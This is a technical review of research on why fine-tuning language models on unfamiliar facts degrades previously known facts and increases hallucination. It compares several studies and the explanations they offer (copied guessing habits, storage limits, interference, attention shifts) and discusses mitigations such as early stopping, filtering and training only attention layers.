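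Training only on Unknown examples lowered overall accuracy by 11.7 points between early stopping and epoch 50. Most of the loss was on HighlyKnown questions, which the model had answered correctly all ten times with greedy decoding before fine-tuning. Weighting each category's change in accuracy by its share of the test questions, we calculate that HighlyKnown questions account for 9.4 points of the loss and MaybeKnown questions for 4.2, while small improvements on the other two categories add back 1.9.

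WeaklyKnown examples, which the model partly knew, caused similar but milder harm. This suggests that the harm increases the less well the model knows a fact, with no sharp boundary at the Unknown category.

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples. Almost all of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy at early stopping was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown examples and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. Perhaps HighlyKnown examples leave too little to correct, since the model already answers them correctly with any prompt. At early stopping, the natural mix did as well as MaybeKnown examples alone, but its accuracy fell more with further training.

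These results also suggest that fine-tuning does more than teach a style or format of answering. All the datasets used the same question format and mix of relations, but the choice of facts changed how much of its existing knowledge the model could use.

### Damage to other relations

The test questions described so far used the same 12 relations as the training data. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the models on seven relations that were absent from fine-tuning, such as who founded a company or who wrote a book. They excluded relations too similar to those in the training data. For example, they left out places of death because the models had trained on places of birth.

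Unknown examples reduced accuracy on the new relations as well, again mostly after the model had learned them. The damage was smaller, at up to 6 points compared with up to 14 on the original relations. A regression for the new relations gave

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U

For the half-Unknown dataset, this predicts a drop from 37.8% to 36.3% as the model learns the Unknown half.

Fine-tuning a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it worse at naming the founders of companies it knows. Gekhman and colleagues think this happens because the model has learned a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Accidental damage to stored facts could produce the same scores, so the result doesn't settle the cause.

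The earlier study tested only one model, but *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) found the same pattern in two others. On EntityQuestions at early stopping, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% after training on Known facts and 28.3% after training on Unknown ones. Mistral-7B scored 36.1% and 21.2%, respectively.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama model trained on Unknown facts scored 66.1% and the one trained on Known facts scored 67.1%. Fine-tuning on short questions about Unknown facts therefore seems to lower scores on other short factual questions much more than on tests with a different format.

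### What a drop in accuracy measures

Gekhman and colleagues count an answer as right only if it exactly matches the expected one. They checked 100 of the pretrained model's answers that failed this test and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the expected answer. Exact matching therefore adds some noise to their sorting of questions into categories, but not enough to explain the large differences between the categories.

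Treating the drop in accuracy as a measure of hallucination requires a bigger inference. The researchers argue that the model fails on Unknown test questions regardless of its fine-tuning data, because none of those facts appear in that data, so a difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must come mostly from facts the model knew before fine-tuning. The breakdown by category supports this.

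But accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model is in its wrong answers, or whether it has lost the fact. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned model may still hold a fact that it no longer gives, and they count the wrong answer as a hallucination either way.

Gong and colleagues provide evidence that much of the knowledge remains in the model after fine-tuning. They prompted their fine-tuned models with solved examples that included written-out reasoning. At early stopping, accuracy on EntityQuestions rose to 43.5% for the Llama model trained on Known facts and to 41.6% for the one trained on Unknown facts, which shrank the gap between them from 12 points to 2. After full training, the prompts reduced the gap from 13.7 points to 3.3. A prompt can't restore information that fine-tuning has erased from the weights, so most of the original gap probably came from failures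 to produce facts that the model still held.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the prompts work, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on Unknown facts. Reasoning may also help a model work out an answer from related facts when it can't recall the fact directly. And the prompts didn't always narrow the gap. For Llama models fine-tuned on MMLU questions, they raised both scores but widened the gap from 2.6 to 12.8 points.

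### How unknown is Unknown?

The label Unknown means that a model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, but the model can still have some knowledge of the fact. If each sample had a 1% chance of being right, all 160 independent samples would be wrong about 20% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they would all be wrong about 85% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely answers rarer than the model's own probabilities would. This temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens. If the answers are single tokens and the most likely wrong answer is 10 times as probable as the right one, it is sampled 100 times as often. A fact that a few exposures have made more probable, but not yet the model's most likely answer, could easily be classified as Unknown.

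The Unknown category, which is based on sampling the model's answers, still predicts recall well. After fine-tuning, no model in the single-category experiment answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. An alternative method shows the model the right answer and asks whether it is true. When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered fewer of the ones labelled by sampling. Sampling was therefore better at finding facts that the model would fail to recall. These results are only weak evidence that the model has no trace of those facts, because the test after fine-tuning also measured recall.

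Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether such traces affect learning in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. The facts were identifiers for medical terms in a standard catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. For example, ataxia is HP:0001251. These codes are useful for testing because a model can hardly guess them from the meanings of the terms.

Before fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each of 800 terms at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term. They then trained the model for 20 epochs, with five differently worded prompts per term in each epoch.

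The model gave the right identifier for 2.8% of the terms before training and had learned 71.9% by the end. On average, it learned terms with latent knowledge in 2.9 epochs and the others in 11.4. Among terms with latent knowledge, the model learned those it had identified correctly in at least 10% of samples in 1.0 epoch, and the rest in 3.4.

The model is more likely to have latent knowledge of common terms, so frequency could explain part of this difference. The researchers adjusted for how often each term and its identifier appeared in medical papers, and for how many diseases were linked to the term. The model still learned terms it had latent knowledge of at roughly 2.7 times the rate of the others, averaged over training. The number of linked diseases had an effect of similar size.

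By the end, after about 100 exposures, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without, so fine-tuning can teach even facts that sampling does not detect. The higher rate for terms with latent knowledge suggests that Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown category mixes facts that would need only a few exposures with facts that have to be learned almost from nothing. Their sampling was also less sensitive to unlikely answers, so they could have classified some facts with latent knowledge by the 2026 definition as Unknown.

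In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 400 held-back terms. Of the 379 held-back terms that the model initially got wrong, it gave the right identifier for 22 at some point during training. Nearly all the improvement was on terms the model had latent knowledge of. This resembles what Gekhman and colleagues saw with MaybeKnown examples, where training on some facts made others easier to recall.

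The model initially knew 43 of the 800 terms, and it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once during training. At any given point, it was about 90% less likely to get a term wrong if the term was in the training data than if it was held back. Latent knowledge measured before training had no detectable protective effect against these errors, but with only 43 terms, a moderate effect would be easy to miss. Some of the errors may also have been temporary.

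### Obscure facts from the pretraining data

Fine-tuning can do harm even when the facts are not completely new to the model. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared well-known facts with obscure ones that the model had seen in pretraining.

The first experiment was a small simulation in which each subject, relation and answer was a single token. Some subjects appeared far more often than others in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning then taught the model to answer when a new question token replaced the relation. Fine-tuning on facts about the most common subjects gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on facts about the rarest ones. The pretrained model could already recall even the facts about rare subjects in their original format, so fine-tuning wasn't teaching it new facts. The accuracy gap narrowed with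 longer pretraining and almost disappeared when subjects had similar frequencies.

An experiment with Llama-7B kept the answers the same and varied only the popularity of the subjects. The researchers chose questions about countries, sports and occupations whose correct answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split the questions into a half about popular subjects and a half about obscure ones, then fine-tuned a model on each half. The test questions also asked about countries, sports and occupations but had different answers, so a model that repeated the training answers would fail.

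The model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5%, and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. Both did better than the model without fine-tuning, which scored 20.1%, so even obscure facts taught the model something useful about how to answer. On the most popular fifth of the test questions, the two fine-tuned models did about equally well, so the advantage of training on popular subjects came from questions about less popular ones. We would expect the opposite if the model did best on questions resembling its training data.

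Popularity is only an indirect measure of what a real model knows, and many obscure facts would probably count as Unknown in Gekhman and colleagues' scheme. The simulation is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can do harm. Its result is consistent with the harm that WeaklyKnown examples did to PaLM 2-S.

The two studies' findings about which facts are best for training may be compatible. Ghosal and colleagues favour the best-known facts, while Gekhman and colleagues found that MaybeKnown examples work better than HighlyKnown ones. But Ghosal and colleagues compared halves of a dataset, and HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions together make up about half of EntityQuestions, so a half made up of the more popular facts could well contain many of both.

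They also found that a random half of the data did almost as well as the popular half. This fits the results at early stopping, where some Unknown examples in a mixed dataset did little harm. But less familiar examples were not always harmless at early stopping. On history questions from MMLU, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the facts it knew best and 58.8% after training on all the facts, even though the researchers tuned the stopping point for each dataset.

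### When every fact in a relation is unknown

Gekhman and colleagues kept the share of Unknown examples about the same for every relation, so a dataset that was 25% Unknown had about 25% Unknown examples for birthplaces, 25% for capitals and so on. Their results therefore can't show whether having unknown facts all of one kind makes a difference.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university major and a university. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of the people. They then used 1,000 of these people for fine-tuning questions about known facts and the other 1,000 for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people, who appeared in no biography, provided the unknown facts.

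Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, partly because most new facts in real fine-tuning data are about subjects that already appeared in the model's pretraining data.

The baseline model trained for three epochs on questions about known people for all four attributes. For each of the other models, the questions about one attribute were only about unknown people, while those about the other three stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on the test people, whose facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions.

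| Attribute with unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Major | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

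In every case, the model lost at least half of its accuracy on the attribute it had learned only from unknown people. Accuracy on the other three attributes changed by about 3 points at most. Accuracy on the real questions fell by an average of about 18% of the baseline score, a larger relative loss than on those three attributes. The known examples in the training data probably helped the model retain the three attributes, but no such examples covered the real facts.

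Dang and colleagues next replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts for one attribute with unknown ones, and either kept or removed the remaining known examples of that attribute. When they kept the known examples, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated. Removing them made accuracy much lower even at small replacement rates, although the number of unknown examples was the same. The researchers conclude that a small relation made up entirely of unknown facts can do more harm than a larger number of unknown facts mixed with known ones.

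The comparison is weaker with 5% unknown facts and no known ones, because the model trains on very few questions about that attribute and so also gets less practice at answering them. Training another model on equally few known examples would show how much of the loss comes from the lack of practice. The results in the table don't have this weakness, because the number of questions per attribute stayed the same.

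Repeating the experiment with four real relations from EntityQuestions gave a smaller but still large effect. When one relation was entirely unknown, accuracy on that relation fell by an average of 37% of the baseline score, compared with 3% for the other three. Larger models fared no better with the invented people. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by an average of 81% of the baseline for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and 74% for one with 32 billion, although the two were trained with different settings.

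The damage also appeared much earlier than in PaLM 2-S. After one epoch, the small Qwen model had lost 52% of its accuracy on the affected attribute. One likely reason is that it had no known examples of that attribute to learn from. But PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping after training only on Unknown examples, so a lack of known examples can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen model had learned the test facts only recently, from 5 to 50 rewordings of each biography, and may have forgotten them more easily as a result. The smaller loss of accuracy on real facts is consistent with this.

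Unknown facts also lowered accuracy when they appeared in reasoning questions, such as one asking for the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Training on this task with unknown people lowered accuracy on it from 67.7% to 9.1%, but accuracy on direct questions about death years stayed at about 67%. Across all 12 reasoning tasks, the average drop was largest on the task with the unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on average on direct questions than on other reasoning tasks, but the results varied a lot. Accuracy on majors, for example, ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% depending on which task used unknown people, compared with 29.7% for the baseline.

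The same problem arises in continued pretraining. Dang and colleagues joined the questions and answers into ordinary training text and continued pretraining on it. With batches of 16 sequences, training on birth-year questions about unknown people lowered accuracy on birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. With batches of one, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. Shorter sequences and ten times as much data also made the damage severe. All three changes increase the number of weight updates, which the researchers think is the deciding factor. The damage in the first run therefore seems to have been milder because the model had trained so little on the unknown facts, not because continued pretraining is inherently safer.

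## Why learning new facts damages old ones

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a model that learns new facts in fine-tuning starts to answer wrongly about facts it already knew.

As John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk, supervised fine-tuning may teach the model to answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact, because training rewards an answer to every question. The model may instead run out of storage, so that new facts displace old ones. Interference may also be the cause, where storing a new key-value pair changes the answer for an old pair with a similar key. Finally, fine-tuning may shift the model's attention from the subject's name to the surrounding words.

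| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Copied habit | Wrong answers resemble the answers to unknown facts in the training data, whatever the new names look like |
| Full storage | Damage grows with the amount of new information and affects old facts of every kind |
| Interference | Damage is worst for old subjects that resemble the new ones |
| Shifted attention | Attention to names falls along with accuracy, and preventing this reduces the damage |

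Limited storage and interference are hard to separate in theory. A simple associative memory runs out of room because the overlaps between its keys create too much noise, so a full memory is an extreme case of interference. Experiments can usefully test whether the damage depends on how many facts the model learns or on which facts it learns.

### Copied answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the best case for the copied habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the idea that a model can't easily learn an arbitrary answer about an unfamiliar subject, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. They call this a "blind guess", meaning the set of answer probabilities that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses the same set for every unfamiliar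 training example.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model that doesn't know the facts guesses best by giving each target answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. A model at the no-knowledge baseline guesses this way.

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on its blind guess whenever it was given another unfamiliar question. They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. To measure how familiar each question was to the model, they gave it a few solved examples before fine-tuning and checked how well it answered the question. They then fine-tuned several copies of the model, varying only the target answers.

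Two models were each trained on a different dataset of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The first dataset had equal numbers of A, B, C and D answers for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The second had the same even mix for familiar questions, but only B and C answers for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

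The researchers also used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, to train three models:

- A model trained on the right answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said so increasingly often as familiarity fell.
- A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but not matched to unfamiliar questions, said it about equally often at every level of familiarity.

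The last model shows that the result depends on which questions the "I don't know" answers go with, not on how many there are. The model must therefore have some internal signal of how familiar a question is.

The pattern also held in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training reinforces those with high rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a four-option question, random guessing therefore averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When declining to answer scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly declined them when declining scored 0.

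The same pattern appeared in reward models, which score another model's answers. A reward model tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, and as wrong if they were all wrong answers.

These experiments are good evidence about how models respond to unfamiliar questions, because the target answers were the only difference between the models. They are much weaker evidence about how models lose facts, since the models still did well on familiar questions.

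The copied habit also does not easily explain when known facts are lost. Blind guessing helps the model most before it has memorised the unfamiliar examples, but Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the damage to known facts came later, as the model memorised those examples. Blind guessing could cause earlier damage if the model began guessing about familiar subjects too. Ghosal and colleagues proved in a theoretical setting that training on poorly stored facts can have this effect. The model learns to ignore the subject's name and gives a generic plausible answer, even though the right one is still in its weights.

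### Old facts lost within a few hundred steps

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their standard biography model, which had learned facts about 64,000 people, on biographies of new people. The loss on the original people rose sharply within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the damage worse.

The loss on the original people could rise almost to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model still answered some questions about them correctly. In some runs, its performance on these people later improved slightly without further training on their biographies. The model must therefore have retained some of its knowledge about them.

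A lack of storage can't easily explain the collapse, because it happens before the model has stored much new information. The model also had plenty of spare capacity. Six attributes at 6.8 nats each come to about 59 bits per person, or 3.8 million bits for the whole population. That is about 0.1 bits for each of the model's 44 million weights, compared with the 1 bit per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures.

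Fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause either. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model answered about half the questions about the other 120,000 people correctly. Fine-tuning on those 120,000 raised that share to almost 70%. Neither this fine-tuning nor fine-tuning on the celebrities, whom the model already knew well, caused the rapid loss of old facts that fine-tuning on new people did.

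The researchers then tested whether the new biographies had disrupted the model's attention. In a run with 4,000 new people, they tracked how strongly the model attended to the name when predicting the first token of an answer, how it combined the parts of the name, and how widely it spread its attention overall. These measures barely changed while the model's recall of the old facts collapsed.

The same collapse occurred without attention, in a small network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. The network first learned 8,192 pairs, each linking a key to one of 30 values. The keys and values were random vectors of 64 numbers, standing in for names and attributes. When the network then trained on new pairs, it lost the old ones rapidly and learned the new ones more slowly. Further training on old pairs caused no such loss.

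The toy network shows that feed-forward weights alone can produce the effect, but not that they are the only cause in a language model. It was also much closer to its storage limit than a language model is. Storing its 8,192 pairs takes about 40,000 bits, or more than 1 bit per weight, so limited capacity may have contributed to its forgetting.

### New names that resemble old ones

If interference is the cause, new subjects should do more damage when they resemble subjects the model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with new facts that each paired an invented place with a real country. Every fact used the same question, "Which country is X located in?"

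Half the experiments used made-up place names that recombined tokens from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case. The researchers then measured how far its accuracy on real places outside the training data had fallen from its peak during fine-tuning.

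Learning a million places with names that resemble real ones lowered accuracy on the real places by 39 percentage points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at any scale. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented or random ones made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million such names and by 4 points with a million identifiers.

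The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with tokens from identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's last-layer vectors for each kind with those for real cities, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

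| New names | Average cosine with real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity existed before the model learned any of the new facts, so the damage didn't cause it. The order of the four cosines was also the same in all but the earliest layers.

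These results are strong evidence that running out of storage isn't what damages old facts. An identifier with eight random characters should take up at least as much room as a name made of familiar fragments, yet it did far less harm. Even at 40 bits each, a million facts would take up only 40 million bits, while a model with 1.5 billion weights can hold about 3 billion at 2 bits per weight. Pretraining may already have filled most of that space, so this calculation is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two kinds of name.

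The evidence against the copied habit is weaker. The model got equal practice at answering questions about unknown subjects from both kinds of place, so a habit that applied to every question should have done equal damage. But the model could learn a habit that applies only to certain kinds of names. Every identifier begins with "Loc", an obvious cue that the place isn't real. Names like "Bergadena" lack that cue, so a habit learned from them could easily carry over to Milan.

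### How a new entry disturbs an old answer

The same study used the associative memory to explain why similarity should matter. In the basic formula, the matrix W stores each subject's key k with its answer vector u. For a subject with key k, the score of answer y is the dot product of u_y with Wk, and the model converts these scores to probabilities.

Suppose we fine-tune this memory on a new fact whose right answer is a. Let p_y be the probability that the model currently gives to answer y for the new subject. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of y is p_y for a wrong answer and p_a − 1 for the right one. A training step with learning rate η moves against these slopes and changes the matrix by

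ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ

where ū = Σ p_y u_y is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This adds the right answer under the new key and removes some of what the model currently predicts.

When the model looks up an old subject, it uses the changed matrix. Multiplying ΔW by the old key shows how much the score of each answer y changes for the old subject:

change in score = η × [u_y·(u_a − ū)] × (k_new·k_old)

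The part in brackets depends only on the answers. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches the old subject. If the keys are at right angles, the old answers don't change.

For example, suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Before the update, it gives Greece a probability of 5% and Italy 60%. If the answer vectors are at right angles with length 1 and η = 1, the update raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.95 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.60. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the same update raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.67 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.42. Italy's lead over Greece for Milan therefore shrinks by about 1.09.

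If Italy originally scored 3 points higher than Greece as the answer for Milan, three such updates would make Greece the top answer. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take 20 updates.

The example also shows how overconfidence about new subjects can make the damage worse. The score for Italy falls by 0.60 because the model wrongly favoured Italy for Bergadena. If the model had spread its probability evenly over 200 countries, the score would have fallen by only 0.005. The biography model was also overconfident about new people, and Zucchet and colleagues think the many steps needed to correct its predictions about them give the old facts time to degrade.

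With many new facts, the changes partly cancel, because different facts push towards different answers. What remains behaves like random noise, and its typical size grows in proportion to

η√(S/d)

where d is the length of the keys and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Four times as many facts with the same average overlap would therefore double the noise. The model forgets an old fact when the noise exceeds the lead of its right answer, so facts with a small lead should be easier to lose.

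The evidence is mixed on whether less well-known facts suffer more. After Qwen was fine-tuned on real questions, half of them Unknown, its accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions and 13 on HighlyKnown ones. But PaLM 2, fine-tuned only on Unknown examples, lost more accuracy on HighlyKnown questions than on MaybeKnown ones.

The formula also works poorly for comparing experiments of different sizes. Using the cosines from the last layer, a million identifiers give S = 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give S = 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The raw cosine probably exaggerates the relevant overlap, perhaps because vectors for all kinds of text share a common component. The theory explains the order of the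 four kinds of name at a fixed scale, but it can't predict the size of the loss from these measurements.

The researchers describe the theory as qualitative. Its proof assumes, for instance, that every new fact has a different answer, but countries repeat many times in their data. It also treats the keys as fixed, although their measurements show that the vectors for old places move during training.

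They measured this movement by comparing the middle-layer vector at the last token of a real place's name before and during fine-tuning. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) rose to about 0.05 in the first epoch with both kinds of new name. It then stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 0.11 with name-like places. The vectors for real places also moved relative to one another. So learning name-like places appears to alter the keys of old facts as well as the values stored under them. Either change could cause a wrong answer, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

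### Attention to the subject's name

Dang and colleagues concluded that attention is an important part of the problem. In experiments with invented people, they measured how strongly the model attended to a person's name when producing the first token of a fact about that person. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was strongest.

As the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data rose, attention to names fell along with accuracy. Both fell faster when the researchers removed the remaining known facts about the same attribute. The same link appeared in the reasoning tasks and with real facts from EntityQuestions.

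A correlation like this could arise because both changes have the same cause, so the researchers also added a penalty to the training loss that kept the outputs of every attention layer close to their values before fine-tuning. With this penalty, unknown facts did much less damage to accuracy on the same attribute and on real questions. A shorter training run can't explain the benefit, because the models with the penalty could train for up to ten epochs instead of three, stopping when training accuracy passed 95%.

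However, on real questions and questions about the other attributes, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it. Accuracy on the real questions still held up better with the penalty, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation for the benefit.

Penalizing changes to the outputs of attention layers also discourages many changes elsewhere in the network, including some that could cause interference. An attention layer's output depends on the vectors it receives as well as on where it attends, and earlier feed-forward layers help produce those vectors.

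The reported fall in attention is also relative, because Dang and colleagues compared each model with one fine-tuned only on known facts. They found evidence that training on known facts normally raises attention to names. When they applied the penalty to this comparison model, its attention to names was 9.2% lower and its accuracy 3.7% lower than without the penalty. In a model trained on unknown facts, attention may therefore have risen less than usual rather than fallen below its level before fine-tuning.

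In another experiment, Dang and colleagues tested whether the damage spreads to questions with similar words or similar meanings. They trained a model on one type of reasoning question about people it didn't know, then tested it on variants of that question about people it knew. For example, if the training question was "Who died first, A or B?", a variant with similar words was "Who died later, A or B?", and a variant with the same meaning asked the model to identify which individual had died at an earlier date. The table gives averages over 12 types of question.

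| Test question | Share of tokens in common | Drop in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same question | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

The results depended heavily on the wording and little on the meaning. Shared wording may also explain why unknown facts in a reasoning task hurt performance on direct questions more than on other reasoning tasks. The direct questions shared 70% to 73% of their tokens with the task that contained the unknown facts, compared with about 60% for the other reasoning tasks.

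Dang and colleagues argue that the model carries disrupted attention patterns over to questions with similar wording. The result also fits interference if the key represents the whole question and not just the name. Two questions with nearly the same words would then have similar keys, even if one asks who died first and the other asks who died later. The damage increased with similarity in this experiment, which varied the question but kept the kind of name the same. The same happened in the invented-place experiments, which varied the name and kept the question the same.

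### How the explanations could fit together

The two studies that measured attention got different results, but differences between their experiments could explain this. Zucchet and colleagues tracked attention over a single run and kept training on biographies, a kind of text in which their model had already learned to find the name. Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions, so their model had to apply its recall circuit in a new format. Training on known facts reinforces attention to the name in that format, because the name leads to a stored answer. An unfamiliar name has no stored answer to retrieve at first, so training on it reinforces this attention less.

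A similar problem occurs on the plateau in pretraining, when the model answers from the relation alone because it can't yet use the name. The stage may be brief or absent if fine-tuning keeps the format of the earlier text, as it did for the biography model. If this account is right, shifted attention should matter most when the format is new and nearly all the facts are unknown. But the account can't explain why the attention difference persisted when Dang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. By then the model had learned over 95% of the unknown facts, so it must have been using the names.

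Attention patching could show how much each mechanism contributes. Researchers could run the fine-tuned model on old questions, replacing its attention patterns with those of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. If this restored the correct answers, the damage would lie mainly in where the model attends. Otherwise, it would lie in the stored associations or in the content that attention moves.

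It is also unclear whether shared tokens or similar meanings matter more. Name-like places share tokens with real places, and the model also represents them somewhat like cities. Before fine-tuning, a simple classifier applied to the model's vectors gave name-like places an average probability of 71% of being a city, compared with 91% for real cities and 29% for identifiers. Replacing a token changes both the spelling and the apparent meaning, so it can't separate the two. The wording experiment suggests that shared tokens matter more, but it varied the questions, not the names. A better test would compare invented cities that share no tokens with the old ones against names of other kinds of things that do share tokens with them.

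According to Dang and colleagues, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun et al., 2025) found that learning new facts made the new answers much more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Interference would have this effect if the contexts have overlapping keys, since the update for Bergadena also raises the score of Greece for Milan. But a model that copies the answers from its training data could behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether an answer spreads mainly to subjects that resemble the one it was learned with or equally to all subjects.

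The experiments favour interference as the main cause of lost facts, at least when the format of the questions is already familiar. Interference explains why the effect depends on names and why it can occur without attention. The copied habit better explains how models answer questions about subjects they never learned, and both can operate in the same model. After learning a million invented places, a model might name a random country for an unknown village out of habit and put Milan in Greece because of interference.

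Teaching the model to say "I don't know" about the invented places should stop it from guessing about the village. But if the interference account is right, that answer would also spread to some extent to similar names, and the model might start saying it doesn't know where Milan is.

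## Adding facts after pretraining with less damage

Fine-tuning data often contains new facts that the model doesn't need to learn. If developers only want to teach a task, such as following instructions, they can protect old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. If they want to teach the new facts, the model has to store them without losing what it already knows. Researchers have tested methods for both cases on models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, and usually far fewer.

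### Stopping early and filtering

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which ends training before the model learns the new facts, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2-S. This requires only a set of questions for checking the model after each epoch, but the choice of questions matters.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. They tested it on 229 questions about facts it had learned before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over the first three epochs, then dropped to 80.3% in the fourth, but a judge model rated the responses best after the fourth epoch. A developer who decided when to stop by response quality alone would therefore have stopped one epoch after factual accuracy peaked.

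Filtering out the Unknown examples before training prevented most of the damage that longer training otherwise did to PaLM 2-S. The main drawback is that sorting the examples requires sampling many answers to every question.

A strict filter can also suppress facts that the model barely knows. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions stayed at about 95%, but its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from roughly 16% to 4–5%. When half the training facts were Unknown, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions was about 14%. The researchers suggest that training on easy facts may make the model worse at retrieving difficult ones. Keeping MaybeKnown examples in the data might help, since training on them gave PaLM 2-S its best overall accuracy.

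### Training only the attention layers

Freezing part of the network can prevent a model from learning new facts without the need to sort the data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, updating different parts of the model in each run. The last column shows accuracy on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data.

| Weights updated | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
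| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no Unknown examples | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The model with trainable attention learned how to answer the questions but picked up almost none of the new facts. It did slightly worse than the other models on the known training facts, so it learned the task slightly less well.

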